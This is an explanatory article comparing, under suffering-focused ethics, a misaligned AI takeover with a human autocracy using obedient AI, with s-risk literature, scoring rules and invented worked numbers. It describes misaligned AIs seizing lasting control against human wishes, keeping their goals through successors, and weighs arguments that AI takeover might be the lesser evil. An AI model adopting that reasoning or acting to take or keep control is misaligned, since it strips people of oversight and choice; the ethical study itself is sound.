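# How suffering-focused ethics ranks AI takeover against human autocracy

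## The two futures being compared

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. Since about 2011, people who hold such views have tried to work out how space settlement and advanced AI could lead to suffering on an unprecedented scale. Part of that work bears on a choice between two bad futures. In one, AI systems that no human controls take over the world. In the other, a person or small group does so using AI systems that obey them. If one of the two had to happen, which would contain more suffering, and would that settle which is worse?

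If no amount of happiness can make up for suffering, only the suffering in each future counts. Other suffering-focused views let happiness outweigh suffering at some exchange rate, with many units of happiness needed for each unit of suffering, so the good things in each future count too. The comparison assumes that one of the takeovers has already happened, so the probability of each doesn't matter at this stage.

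### AI takeover and human autocracy

In an AI takeover, one or more misaligned AIs gain lasting control of the world against human wishes. "Misaligned" means that they pursue goals their makers did not intend. Humans may or may not survive. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) distinguishes literal extinction, where the AI kills everyone as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, from "value extinction", where some form of humanity survives but the AI runs the future by values that people today would consider worthless.

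An AI takeover can be gradual. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes AI replacing human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and the state, so that people steadily lose influence as voters and consumers. This process counts as a takeover if it ends with AI systems in lasting control against human wishes. The comparison excludes the case where nobody ends up in control and competition decides what happens.

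In a human autocracy, one person or a small group gains lasting control of the world through AI systems that obey them. Alignment, in the narrow sense of getting an AI to do what its operator wants, has succeeded, so the outcome depends on the operator. A benign autocrat would make some effort to protect the welfare of everyone under the regime, including any new kinds of mind its economy creates. An indifferent one wants wealth, glory or a very long life and gives no thought to how pursuing these harms beings out of sight. A cruel one wants some of those beings to suffer. With regard to suffering, the indifferent autocrat may have more in common with an indifferent AI than with the cruel autocrat, since neither wants anyone to suffer or will give up much to prevent it.

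Comparing a typical AI takeover with a typical autocracy could mislead, because the outcomes within each future vary so widely. DiGiovanni argues in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group devoted to preventing large-scale suffering, that moving from the worst outcomes to the median one would avoid many times more suffering than moving from the median to no suffering at all. If he is right, a rare outcome can add more to a future's expected suffering (the suffering in each outcome, weighted by its probability) than all the ordinary outcomes together. The ranking could then depend on how likely the extreme cases are under AI and human rule.

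### Why either could be permanent

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives three reasons why past tyrannies ended. Rulers die, they have only partial influence over what their successors will care about, and any institution they leave behind may stop pursuing their aims.

AI could remove all three limits. The essay imagines that if Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or train an AI that closely imitated his personality, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A ruler's regime could also continue without him. He could train an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, put it in charge of military and police machines, and store copies of its weights (the numbers that fix a trained model's behaviour) in several places. People or machines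 would periodically reload the original to check that later systems still followed the constitution. Forethought expects most new beings in such a world to be AIs whose preferences somebody chooses, so a dictator could have a population that sincerely approves of him and little need for surveillance. That population would not necessarily suffer less.

A misaligned AI could reach the same outcome more easily, because it does not age and can copy itself. It also has a reason to keep its current goals. As DiGiovanni explains, it judges every plan by those goals, so it will tend to make sure that its later versions and any successors it builds pursue them too.

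Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as the rule of one person's values, so stable that later generations cannot change it. Forethought prefers a looser definition from *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the world locks in if its long-run shape was notably uncertain before and only a much smaller set of possibilities remains afterwards. This definition also covers a ruler who could change course but never does, and a regime that keeps changing but only within narrow bounds.

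Lock-in could still fail. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) reports Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that an AI in sole charge of the Earth might fear rivals from elsewhere in space. It would then rush to build more powerful successors whose goals it could not fully check, and its original goals would be lost over time. An autocrat who relies on AI could face the same pressure. A tyranny that lasts a million years contains ten thousand times as much suffering as an otherwise identical one that lasts a century, so how long each ruler's values would hold may matter as much as what those values are.

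### Whose suffering counts

An impartial standard treats equal suffering as equally bad, whoever undergoes it and whatever their species or substrate (the material a mind runs on, such as nerve cells or computer chips). The Center for Reducing Suffering, another research group in this field, uses this standard. Sentientism's *S-Risks with Tobias Baumann* describes the group's aim as a future with less suffering, "taking all sentient beings into account". Impartiality does not imply that a chicken can suffer as intensely as a person. It also does not determine how suffering weighs against happiness, so someone who gives the two equal weight can be as impartial as someone who gives suffering more.

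The standard covers many beings that a ranking by human victims would leave out. Animals already far outnumber people. About 70 billion land animals were killed for meat in 2020 alone, according to DiGiovanni. Digital minds could outnumber both, if AI systems, simulated people or animals, or anything else that runs on a computer can be sentient. Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds, about a million billion times the present human population, and that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies.

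On figures like these, the fate of the eight billion people alive at the takeover hardly changes the total, whether an AI kills them or an autocrat oppresses them. The ranking depends on what each ruler's computers run for the rest of the future.

The comparison depends on whether machines can suffer. Daniel (2017) said in the talk *S-risks* that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow artificial sentience in principle. DiGiovanni calls the question philosophically controversial. If machines cannot suffer, an AI that killed all humans and filled space with equipment might leave very little suffering, while an autocrat would still rule over people and animals who could suffer.

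### Suffering risks

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a cosmic scale, far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. A future can contain such suffering without being bad for most of its inhabitants. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Althaus and Gloor, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) gives the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. This event counts as an s-risk even though only one being in ten billion is unhappy.

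Two definitions of s-risk are in use. The *S-risk FAQ* quotes the essay's older wording, which measures a possible future against the suffering in Earth's history. The essay's current text refers to "cosmically significant amounts" of suffering, where significant means significant relative to the suffering one expects in the future. Under this newer definition, someone who already expects a great deal of future suffering will count fewer events as s-risks. The older definition makes it easier to compare two futures because its standard doesn't depend on a forecast.

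The idea of s-risks goes back to Tomasik, who argued in an essay that settling space would probably multiply suffering even if human values guided it. Althaus and Gloor credit him with essentially coining the term. They distinguished s-risks from existential risks, which philosophers had defined as threats to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. That definition covered both an empty future and a hellish one. Nick Bostrom had included a "hellish" level of severity in a chart of risks but placed no concrete outcome there, and Sotala and Gloor argued in 2017 that plausible paths led to it. Work weighing such outcomes against extinction continues, for instance in Knutsson (2025), *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*.

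*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts s-risks by cause. Incidental suffering is a by-product of pursuing some other goal. To predict human behaviour, for example, an AI might run vast numbers of simulated people, detailed enough to feel, and put them through whatever situations it needed to study. Agential suffering is suffering that someone inflicts on purpose, from cruelty, revenge or ideology, or as a threat. For example, a dictator might use advanced medicine to keep his enemies alive for endless torture.

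Factory farming illustrates incidental suffering, since the farmer wants cheap meat and the animals' misery is a side effect. Baumann does not count it as an s-risk, because an s-risk must involve several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today. He also describes natural s-risks, such as wild animals suffering on many planets with no powerful agent involved, but finds them less worrying. If a ruler spread wild animals through space, their suffering would be incidental rather than natural.

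Some of these causes could arise under either ruler. An autocrat's economy could rely on digital workers whose suffering he never thinks about. An AI that takes no pleasure in cruelty could mistreat minds, or threaten to, in order to blackmail someone who cares about them.

### The assumption of an empty universe

People often picture an AI takeover as killing all of humanity, with nothing that matters happening afterwards. If that were so, a view that counts only suffering would rank the takeover above almost any autocracy, because an empty universe contains no suffering.

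Tomasik made this point in his original essay with the example of a paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make more paperclips. If it is intelligent enough to defeat humanity, it will need mines, factories and energy plants, and machines intelligent enough to design and run them. It will also want to do science, perhaps with experiments on sentient creatures. Althaus and Gloor add that settling space helps with almost any goal because it provides the most resources, and that an AI with no concern for suffering would accept it for even the slightest gain. Forethought also expects that an AI which disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing AI civilisation. Calling AI takeover bad for the long term therefore means judging an AI civilisation to be worse than a human one.

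These arguments are good reasons to stop treating an empty universe as the default. It is much harder to say how much suffering the universe would contain. That depends on whether the machines an AI finds useful can suffer, and on how hard it would be to build them so that they don't. DiGiovanni regards that difficulty as an open question and thinks an s-risk from such labour is unlikely if avoiding the suffering turns out to be very easy. Tomasik thought that some paperclippers might cause significantly more suffering than an AI with humane goals, and others less. Althaus and Gloor note that the machinery could also include happy minds, which matters to any view that lets happiness offset suffering.

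### What researchers have compared

Most of this literature compares AI under human control with AI outside it. Tomasik asked whether space settlement guided by human values would cause less suffering than settlement by a rogue AI. DiGiovanni asked whether aligning AI with human intentions would prevent s-risks, and concluded that alignment appears neither sufficient nor necessary. Humans in control might neglect digital minds, and alignment would give a malevolent person a more reliable tool.

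The uncontrolled side of that comparison is close to an AI takeover, so findings about it apply fairly well to one. The controlled side matches human autocracy much less closely, because "human control" includes democracies, coalitions of states and long public deliberation as well as dictatorships, which may be among the worst of these. Even firm evidence that human control leads to less suffering on average would therefore not show that autocracy does.

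Published comparisons of an AI ruler with a human one are more recent. *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) leans towards AI takeover as the better outcome, but it judges the two rulers by human moral standards in general, and a ranking by suffering alone could be different. A commenter on the LessWrong copy recalled that the question had earlier been a common topic at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and that various people had concluded that a human takeover was probably better.

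## How suffering-focused views score a future

Ranking the two futures requires a rule that turns the happiness and suffering in each into a score. Let H be the happiness in a future and S the suffering, each summed over every sentient being for as long as the future lasts. On the total view, the score is H − S, so a future scores above zero if it contains more happiness than suffering, and an empty universe scores zero.

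Suffering-focused views change this rule in different ways. Toby Ord's 2013 essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* sorts several of them by how much happiness counts. Ord wrote it to talk friends out of such views, but people on both sides of the debate have used his categories.

### The scoring rules

Negative-leaning utilitarianism, which Ord calls weak negative utilitarianism, scores a future as H − kS, where k is the number of units of happiness needed to offset one unit of suffering and is greater than 1. With k = 10, a future scores above zero only if it contains more than ten times as much happiness as suffering. Ord also allows k to vary with the amount of suffering. Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist defended a view of this kind in 1995, starting from "the firm intuition that unhappiness and suffering have greater weight than happiness" (quoted in Knutsson's 2016 reply to Ord).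 Jamie Mayerfeld has since defended a similar view.

On strict negative utilitarianism, the score is −S. Happiness matters only as a means of preventing suffering, and the best possible score is zero. An empty universe also scores zero, which R. N. Smart raised as an objection when he named the view in 1958. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad has defended the position that "only pain matters morally". *Minimalist Axiologies* (Ajantaival, 2024) opens with the question that divides all these views, whether creating other things can ever counterbalance suffering. On a minimalist axiology (a theory of value without any independent goods), nothing can counterbalance it.

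Lexical views give suffering strict priority over happiness, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second. In the purest form, the future with less suffering is better, and happiness matters only when suffering is equal. Clark Wolf has defended a similar view for choices about population. On a lexical threshold view, only sufficiently intense suffering has this priority. The future with less suffering beyond the threshold (S*) is better however happy the other one is, and H − S can decide between futures with equal S*. Edmund Gurney held a similar view in 1887, and Joseph Mendola, Brian Tomasik and Magnus Vinding have since defended others. Ord also places David Pearce here, for writing that no amount of happiness could "notionally justify the indescribable horrors of Auschwitz".

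*Tranquilism* (Gloor, 2017) proposes a different account of what makes an experience bad. A moment is bad for someone to the extent that they have a craving, meaning a consciously felt need for the experience to change. A moment without cravings is perfect, whether it consists of ecstasy, meditation or absorption in a game. A future's score is −C, where C is the sum of all cravings weighted by their strength. This is similar to strict negative utilitarianism, but the two can differ on which experiences are bad. People with pain asymbolia report feeling pain that doesn't bother them. On Gloor's account, that pain isn't bad for them, but a smoker who longs for a cigarette is suffering a little. Gloor offers tranquilism only as an account of experience, so someone who accepts it can still think that achieving one's goals matters in its own right.

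Antifrustrationism applies a similar idea to preferences. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having it. Only frustrated preferences then affect the score, which is −F. If a dictator fills his realm with AIs that sincerely approve of him, their approval adds nothing to the score, and their other preferences lower it only if they are frustrated.

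Asymmetric person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be good or bad only for someone. Nobody misses out if a happy person never comes into existence, but a miserable person who exists is badly off, so creating a miserable life lowers the score and creating a happy one leaves it unchanged. Johann Frick has defended this asymmetry about procreation. Happiness still counts for anyone who exists in both futures, but over the long run almost everyone would exist in only one of them. The score is then close to minus the total misery of lives not worth living. On many versions, a person's happiness can make up for their own suffering, which is impossible if the score is −S.

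| View | Score of a future | What happiness contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Total | H − S | One unit offsets one unit of suffering |
| Negative-leaning | H − kS, with k above 1 | k units offset one unit of suffering |
| Strict negative utilitarian | −S | Nothing, unless it prevents suffering |
| Lexical threshold | Less S* is better; H − S breaks ties | Offsets suffering below the threshold |
| Tranquilist | −C (cravings) | Nothing, unless it keeps cravings away |
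| Antifrustrationist | −F (frustrated preferences) | A satisfied preference adds nothing |
| Asymmetric person-affecting | Roughly minus the misery of lives not worth living | Counts within a life, or for people who exist in both futures |

All of these are rules for judging how good or bad an outcome is. Someone can accept one of them and still think that rights, promises or respect for other people's values limit what anyone may do to bring about the better outcome.

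### Why suffering might weigh more

The best-known argument for an asymmetry between suffering and happiness comes from Karl Popper, who wrote that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is doing well anyway. Ord reads this as one of three rules of thumb for public policy, but the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian”* argues that Popper meant it as a general moral claim. On either reading, the intuition supports giving suffering some priority but doesn't show how much.

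Gloor supports the asymmetry with an example. You are lying half asleep in a comfortable bed when you learn that a one-minute walk through the cold would bring you two hours of the most intense pleasure of your life, which you would not remember afterwards. Gloor thinks that going is fine if you want to, but that staying contentedly in bed is fine too. Staying would be much harder to defend if the same walk would spare you two hours of agony. A hedonist, who thinks pleasure is good in itself, can reply that you miss out on something good by staying in bed, whether or not you feel its absence. Gloor accepts that introspection may not settle the matter, and that people who rarely have strong cravings may find his account less convincing.

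As the Center for Reducing Suffering points out, classical utilitarianism implies that creating any amount of extreme suffering would be a net benefit if it made enough very happy individuals even happier. A negative-leaning view has the same implication however high its exchange rate. With k = 10, the happy group just has to be ten times larger. Anyone who finds this unacceptable therefore needs a lexical view or strict negative utilitarianism.

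Mogensen (2022) shows in *The weight of suffering* that a threshold view follows from assumptions that many people would accept one by one. He assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that adding the same people to both sides of a comparison never changes the result. He also assumes that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives just short of being worth living. Finally, he assumes that no group of good lives, however large or excellent, could make up for adding unlimited numbers of those slightly bad lives.

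Suppose one tortured life were no worse than a million slightly bad ones. Two tortured lives would then be no worse than two million slightly bad ones, and so on for any number of tortured lives. That contradicts the premise about torture, so one tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives. Since enough slightly bad lives outweigh any group of good lives, one tortured life also outweighs any number of good lives.

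Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion, and he looks for an assumption to give up. He can't take rejecting transitivity seriously. If adding the same people to both sides of a comparison could change the result, then what happened in ancient Egypt could bear on whether we should have children today. Some populations may not be comparable, but even then a weaker threshold view survives, on which no number of good lives can make up for some larger number of tortured ones. Otherwise, one could accept that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of agony, or that some lives are so good that they justify any number of slightly bad ones. Rejecting threshold views altogether means accepting at least one of these awkward claims.

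Mogensen is less persuaded by direct appeals to intuition. In Ursula Le Guin's story about the city of Omelas, everyone's happiness depends on the misery of one child in a cellar, and a few citizens walk away. Mayerfeld takes a similar story as evidence that no amount of happiness could outweigh such suffering. Mogensen thinks readers are reacting to the wrong of using a child for others' happiness. He imagines a case where the child lives in a far-off country and the happiness of Omelas no longer depends on her misery, though rescuing her would still destroy it. He no longer has the intuition in that case. Mayerfeld reports that he still has it after a similar change to his story.

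### Objections and replies

Ord objects that the exchange rate k may not mean anything, because happiness and suffering have no obvious common unit. If we define a unit of each by its moral importance, one unit of happiness matters as much as one unit of suffering, and k is 1 by definition. If we define it by how much an experience adds to or subtracts from a person's wellbeing, a k above 1 leads to what Ord considers the main argument against all these views. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness. Each of them would be better off. With k = 10, however, the trade scores 10 − 50 = −40 for each person, so it counts as making the world worse even though it benefits everyone.

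The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that the units could measure felt intensity. Suffering of a given intensity could then be worse for a person than happiness of the same intensity is good for them, and k would describe how each contributes to wellbeing, so the trade in Ord's example might not be in anyone's interest. The total view has the same problem because it also needs a common scale. The reply answers the charge of incoherence, but it also implies that an exchange rate means little until its holder explains what a unit is. Someone with k = 1 and someone with k = 10 could agree about every actual choice if they measured happiness in different units.

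Ord also points out that people accept discomfort for enjoyment every day, as when they go to the gym or stay for the end of a film while very hungry. Knutsson replies that a healthy person who exercises or runs for a bus may not be suffering, and that if they are, the effort often prevents more suffering later, such as poor health or disappointment. This reply covers most of the examples, but some people knowingly accept real pain for a joy that prevents no later suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering answers that people often choose things that are bad for them, and that we can just as easily imagine everyone refusing a trade that classical utilitarianism would require.

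Other objections apply only to the stricter views. Ord imagines a utopia full of love and joy that is about to decline into a world where the only pleasures are muzak and potatoes. If the score is −S, preventing this decline makes no difference. On a pure lexical view, it would even be right to cause the decline if that spared one inhabitant a prick from a rose thorn. The Center for Reducing Suffering thinks much of the force of these examples comes from describing a loss. It suggests choosing instead between two worlds that don't exist yet, one blissful and one whose inhabitants are perfectly untroubled and lack nothing they want. This framing suits a comparison of takeovers better, since nearly all the beings in either future don't exist yet, and it makes indifference between the two worlds easier to accept. The thorn prick is still a problem, because many people would create a blissful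 galaxy even if it meant one sore thumb.

Threshold views avoid the pinprick problem, but Ord argues that they require a strange jump. Levels of suffering can be lined up from agony down to a pinprick, with each barely distinguishable from the next. If each level is only finitely many times worse than the one below it, agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick, and enough happiness can outweigh it. A threshold view can avoid this conclusion only if a barely noticeable increase somewhere along the line makes suffering infinitely worse. Knutsson replies that the boundary can be vague, just as some people are bald and others aren't, though no single hair makes the difference. He adds that a defender need only claim that some suffering is worse than any amount of certain other things, which doesn't commit them to calling it "infinitely worse".

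Knutsson also describes a version in which the value of happiness has a ceiling. If all the happiness in a world can be worth at most 1 million units, it can outweigh suffering worth 500,000 but never suffering worth 2 million. In a future that spans galaxies, the value of happiness could reach such a ceiling, and suffering could exceed it, very early. After that, only further suffering would change the score, so the view would work much like strict negative utilitarianism.

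Person-affecting views face the non-identity problem. Suppose a ruler could create either a very happy population or an entirely different one that is only mildly happy. If creating happy lives adds nothing to the score, the ruler has no reason to prefer the happier population. Attempts to solve this problem have led to other implausible results. Fehige's view has also drawn published criticism, and the Center on Long-Term Risk finds the critiques by Arrhenius, Ryberg, Danielsson and Holtug the most interesting.

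Ord also wrote that he knew of no mainstream philosopher who had ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson responds by listing academics who endorsed it or something close to it, including Arrhenius, Bykvist and Thomas Metzinger. He suspects that philosophers who dismiss the view have the strict version in mind, and that giving suffering somewhat more weight has much wider appeal. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, Gustafsson, who wrote *Against Negative Utilitarianism*, acknowledges that many common objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts against classical utilitarianism.

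### Four scenarios and a flawed paradise

Gloor uses four equally long scenarios to show how much these differences matter. In "business as usual", Earth remains the only place with suffering, and poverty, disease, factory farms and the early deaths of most wild animals continue as they are. In "astronomical suffering", space settlement creates vast numbers of minds with little or no happiness. Ninety per cent of them suffer at medium intensity, and the rest suffer strongly or unbearably. In "small paradise", everyone on Earth is always happy and nobody suffers. "Astronomical paradise" extends this across as many galaxies as possible.

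The scores below use invented numbers and assume that a future in space has a million times Earth's population. For each Earth-sized population, paradise produces 3 units of happiness and astronomical suffering produces 1 unit of suffering, because most of that suffering is of medium intensity. The last row is an astronomical paradise with a flaw: 1% of the inhabitants live in constant misery, as intense as the others' happiness.

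| Scenario | H | S | Total view (k = 1) | Negative-leaning (k = 10) | Strict (−S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | 0 | 1,000,000 | −1,000,000 | −10,000,000 | −1,000,000 |
| Business as usual | 1 | 2 | −1 | −19 | −2 |
| Small paradise | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Astronomical paradise | 3,000,000 | 0 | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 0 |
| Flawed paradise | 2,970,000 | 30,000 | 2,940,000 | 2,670,000 | −30,000 |

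On the total view, the largest gap is between the small paradise and the astronomical one, about 3 million units. With k = 10, the largest gap is between business as usual and astronomical suffering, about 10 million units. With these numbers, the largest gap shifts from the first pair to the second at an exchange rate of about 3. On the strict view, the two paradises tie and business as usual is almost as good, so almost all that matters is avoiding astronomical suffering. Tranquilism and antifrustrationism give the same pattern if nobody in paradise has cravings or frustrated preferences.

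The views disagree most about the flawed paradise. On the total view, it is almost as good as the flawless one. With k = 10 it still ranks near the top, and its value falls to zero, roughly level with business as usual, only when k reaches 99. On the strict view, it is 15,000 times worse than business as usual, though it contains only 3% of the suffering in the worst scenario. If the misery of the 1% lies beyond the threshold, a threshold view also ranks it below business as usual, because it then contains ten thousand Earth populations whose suffering no happiness can outweigh.

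People can also focus on the worst scenarios because of their factual beliefs. Ord describes classical utilitarians who give happiness and suffering equal weight but think that reducing suffering is often the more effective way to help. Gloor estimated that a near-ideal astronomical paradise is about 40 times less likely than the whole range of futures in which space settlement produces far less happiness. Few people expect either kind of takeover to lead to a flawless paradise, but a well-meaning autocrat who overlooks some of the minds in his economy could plausibly create a flawed one. The weight given to that 1% could therefore matter more to the ranking than the value of perfection.

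### Minds that may not be sentient

A score also has to count digital minds, which may or may not be sentient. A common way to do this is to multiply four numbers:

expected suffering = number of minds × credence that they are sentient × share that suffer × intensity

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Happiness in digital minds gets the same treatment.

Suppose a ruler runs a trillion digital workers, and we have a 5% credence that they are sentient. If they are, 10% of them suffer, at half the intensity of severe human pain. The expected suffering is 10^12 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.5 billion, equivalent to 2.5 billion people in severe pain for the same length of time. If 10% of eight billion humans also suffer at half that intensity, their suffering equals 400 million on the same scale. The digital workers account for about six times as much expected suffering, even though they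 are probably not sentient. The humans' suffering would be larger only if our credence that the workers are sentient were below 0.8%.

One objection to the figure of 2.5 billion is that it describes neither possible outcome. If all the workers share one design, probably either all of them are sentient or none are. There is then a 95% chance that none suffer and a 5% chance that 100 billion do. Someone who wants above all to avoid the worst outcomes might give that 5% chance more weight than multiplication does, while someone who distrusts speculative risks might give it less.

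Very large numbers make the problem worse. If a star could support 10^25 minds, a one-in-a-billion credence in their sentience would still give an expected 10^16 sentient minds, about a million times the present human population. Many people doubt that such a slim chance should outweigh beings who certainly suffer. But ignoring small chances requires a cutoff, and many risks below the cutoff can add up to one above it.

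Lexical views have particular trouble with risk. If even a tiny chance of creating one tortured mind takes priority over any certain happiness, then happiness will almost never affect a decision. Mogensen mentions the objection that such views cannot handle risk without absurd results, along with several attempts to answer it, but sets the matter aside.

There is also no agreed way to choose between a 5% and a 0.5% credence that a machine can suffer, or to count the minds in a program that runs as a thousand identical copies. An error in the credence changes the estimate of digital suffering by the same proportion. This matters a great deal when most of the suffering in one future belongs to people and animals and most in the other belongs to machines, but less when both rulers would run the same kinds of machine, because the error then scales the digital suffering in both futures equally.

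### Whether AI systems can suffer

As of late 2026, no accepted test can show whether an AI system suffers. A language model's own reports are weak evidence, because it learns from human writing full of descriptions of pain and could produce a convincing complaint without feeling anything. Developers can also train a model to claim or deny feelings, so its denials are weak evidence too. Behaviour that looks like avoiding pain is no more reliable, since a system could learn it by imitating people.

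Researchers can instead look inside a system for the features that theories of consciousness treat as important, but the theories disagree. A program could be conscious if consciousness depends on how a system processes information, but not if it depends on a living body, however intelligent the program became.

A conscious system might not suffer, because a mind could have experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Developers often train a model by using a numerical reward to adjust its weights, and a low reward is not in itself evidence of a bad feeling. On Gloor's account, the system would have to feel a need for its present state to change, and pain asymbolia suggests that even humans can feel pain without that need. Credence that a system suffers should therefore be lower than credence that it is conscious. The formula above allows for this by including the share of sentient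 minds that suffer.

Evidence about whether today's models are sentient would also be a poor guide to the machines of either future. A ruler with advanced technology could build very different systems, including detailed simulations of human or animal brains. The case for sentience would be much stronger for those simulations than for a language model, because they would reproduce the processes that accompany suffering in beings known to suffer. The probability we should assign to machine sentience may therefore differ between the two futures, depending on which machines each ruler would find useful.

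## When the ranking reverses, and when it does not

Suppose someone with a negative-leaning view has estimated the happiness and suffering in both futures. Call them Hh and Sh under the human ruler, and Ha and Sa under the AI. Human autocracy scores Hh − kSh and AI takeover scores Ha − kSa, so autocracy ranks higher when

Hh − Ha > k(Sh − Sa)

The left side is the extra happiness under the autocrat. The right side is the extra suffering under him, multiplied by the exchange rate. If the autocracy contains more of both, the two futures tie at

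k* = (Hh − Ha) / (Sh − Sa)

and the ranking flips there. With a lower exchange rate, the extra happiness is worth the extra suffering, and autocracy ranks higher. With a higher one, AI takeover does. If the AI's future contains more of both, the formula is the same but the flip goes the other way. If one future contains more happiness and less suffering than the other, it ranks higher whatever k is.

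Suffering-focused views have a k above 1, so their ranking can differ from the total view's only if k* is above 1 too. If k* is 0.5, for example, the future with less suffering already ranks first on the total view.

### Three cases with invented numbers

In all three cases below, the autocracy has 30 units of happiness and 3 of suffering, and only the future under AI takeover changes. Each case lists the autocracy's score first, then the AI takeover's.

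| AI's future | Ha | Sa | Scores at k = 1 | Scores at k = 20 | Higher-ranked future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few minds | 4 | 1 | 27, 3 | −30, −16 | Autocracy below k = 13, AI takeover above |
| Few happy minds, more misery | 4 | 5 | 27, −1 | −30, −96 | Autocracy at every k |
| Many happy minds, more misery | 40 | 5 | 27, 35 | −30, −60 | AI takeover below k = 5, autocracy above |

In the first row, the autocrat's civilisation has 26 more units of happiness and 2 more of suffering, so k* is 26 ÷ 2 = 13. In the second row, the AI causes more suffering than the autocrat, so giving suffering more weight increases autocracy's lead, from 28 points at k = 1 to 46 at k = 10, and the ranking never flips. In the third row, AI takeover ranks higher on the total view because of its 10 extra units of happiness, but above k = 5 its 2 extra units of suffering outweigh them.

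A high exchange rate therefore favours whichever kind of ruler causes less suffering, and telling which one that is requires evidence about how AIs and autocrats would behave. Someone who expects suffering-focused views to favour AI takeover is assuming something like the first row.

The flip can also be very sensitive to the estimates of suffering. If the AI in the first row caused 2 units of suffering instead of 1, k* would rise from 13 to 26. At 2.9 units it would be 260, and at 3 there would be no flip. When the two futures contain similar amounts of suffering, a small error in either estimate can matter more than a large disagreement about k.

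If both rulers settle the same amount of space, the size of the future doesn't affect k*, because ten times as many galaxies would mean ten times as much of all four quantities. Size does matter if one ruler expands further than the other. Suppose both run societies with 10 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, but the AI settles twice as many galaxies. Anyone with a k below 10 thinks such societies are good overall and will rank AI takeover higher because it has more of them, while anyone with a k above 10 thinks they are bad overall and will rank autocracy higher.

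On a lexical threshold view, the comparison starts with S*, the suffering beyond the threshold, and the outcome with less total suffering may have more S*. If the autocrat's 3 units were all boredom and mild discomfort, and the AI's 1 unit in the first row were agony, autocracy would rank higher on a threshold view, while AI takeover would still rank higher on the strict view.

### How a rare cruel ruler can change the result

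We don't know which autocrat or AI would take over, so the four quantities have to be expected values, and a few extreme rulers can dominate them.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a sadistic autocracy would contain 1,000 units of suffering, any other autocracy 1 unit, and an AI takeover 5 units. If p is the probability that an autocrat is sadistic, the expected suffering under autocracy is 1,000p + (1 − p). This equals the 5 units from an AI takeover when p is about 0.4%, or one autocrat in 250, even though the other 249 autocracies would each contain only a fifth as much suffering as the takeover. If 1% of autocrats were sadistic, the expected suffering under autocracy would be about 11 units, 10 of them from the sadists.

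A tail like this can make the ranking reverse where it otherwise would not. Suppose the second row of the table included a 1% chance that the autocrat is sadistic, producing 1,000 units of suffering and no happiness. The autocracy's expected happiness would fall slightly, from 30 to 29.7, but its expected suffering would rise from 3 to about 13. Autocracy ranked higher at every exchange rate before this change, but AI takeover would now rank higher when k is above about 3.2.

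AI takeover can also carry a small chance of extreme suffering. One way this could happen is a near miss, in which an AI's goals come close to human values but differ in a way that produces suffering. If one AI takeover in 250 also led to 1,000 units of suffering, the share of sadistic autocrats needed for a tie would rise from 0.4% to 0.8%. The severity of the worst case matters as much as its probability. Without near misses, the tie would occur at a probability of 0.04% if a sadistic autocracy contained 10,000 units of suffering, and at about 4% if it contained 100.

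### Whether the tail should decide

On expected suffering alone, a 1% chance of a sadistic autocrat is enough to make AI takeover the better outcome in the example. Anyone who distrusts this reliance on rare outcomes needs another rule, but Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that any theory of how to value uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. Under a reckless theory, one should give up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. Under a timid theory, it is permissible to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. Under a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

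The same problem arises for suffering. A 99.9% chance of 50 units of suffering seems worse than 5 units for certain, and a 99.8% chance of 500 seems worse still. After ten thousand steps like these, the probability has fallen to about one in 22,000, and the number of units is a 5 followed by ten thousand zeros. If every step makes things worse and "worse than" is transitive, this small chance of enormous suffering is worse than 5 units for certain. Further steps can make the probability as small as you like.

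You could stop the chain by ignoring very small probabilities, or by capping how bad a future can be. But 0.4% isn't very small, and a cutoff of one in a million wouldn't exclude it. A cap of 100 units would raise the probability needed for a tie to 4%, but it would mean that nine tenths of the suffering under the sadistic autocrat made his rule no worse.

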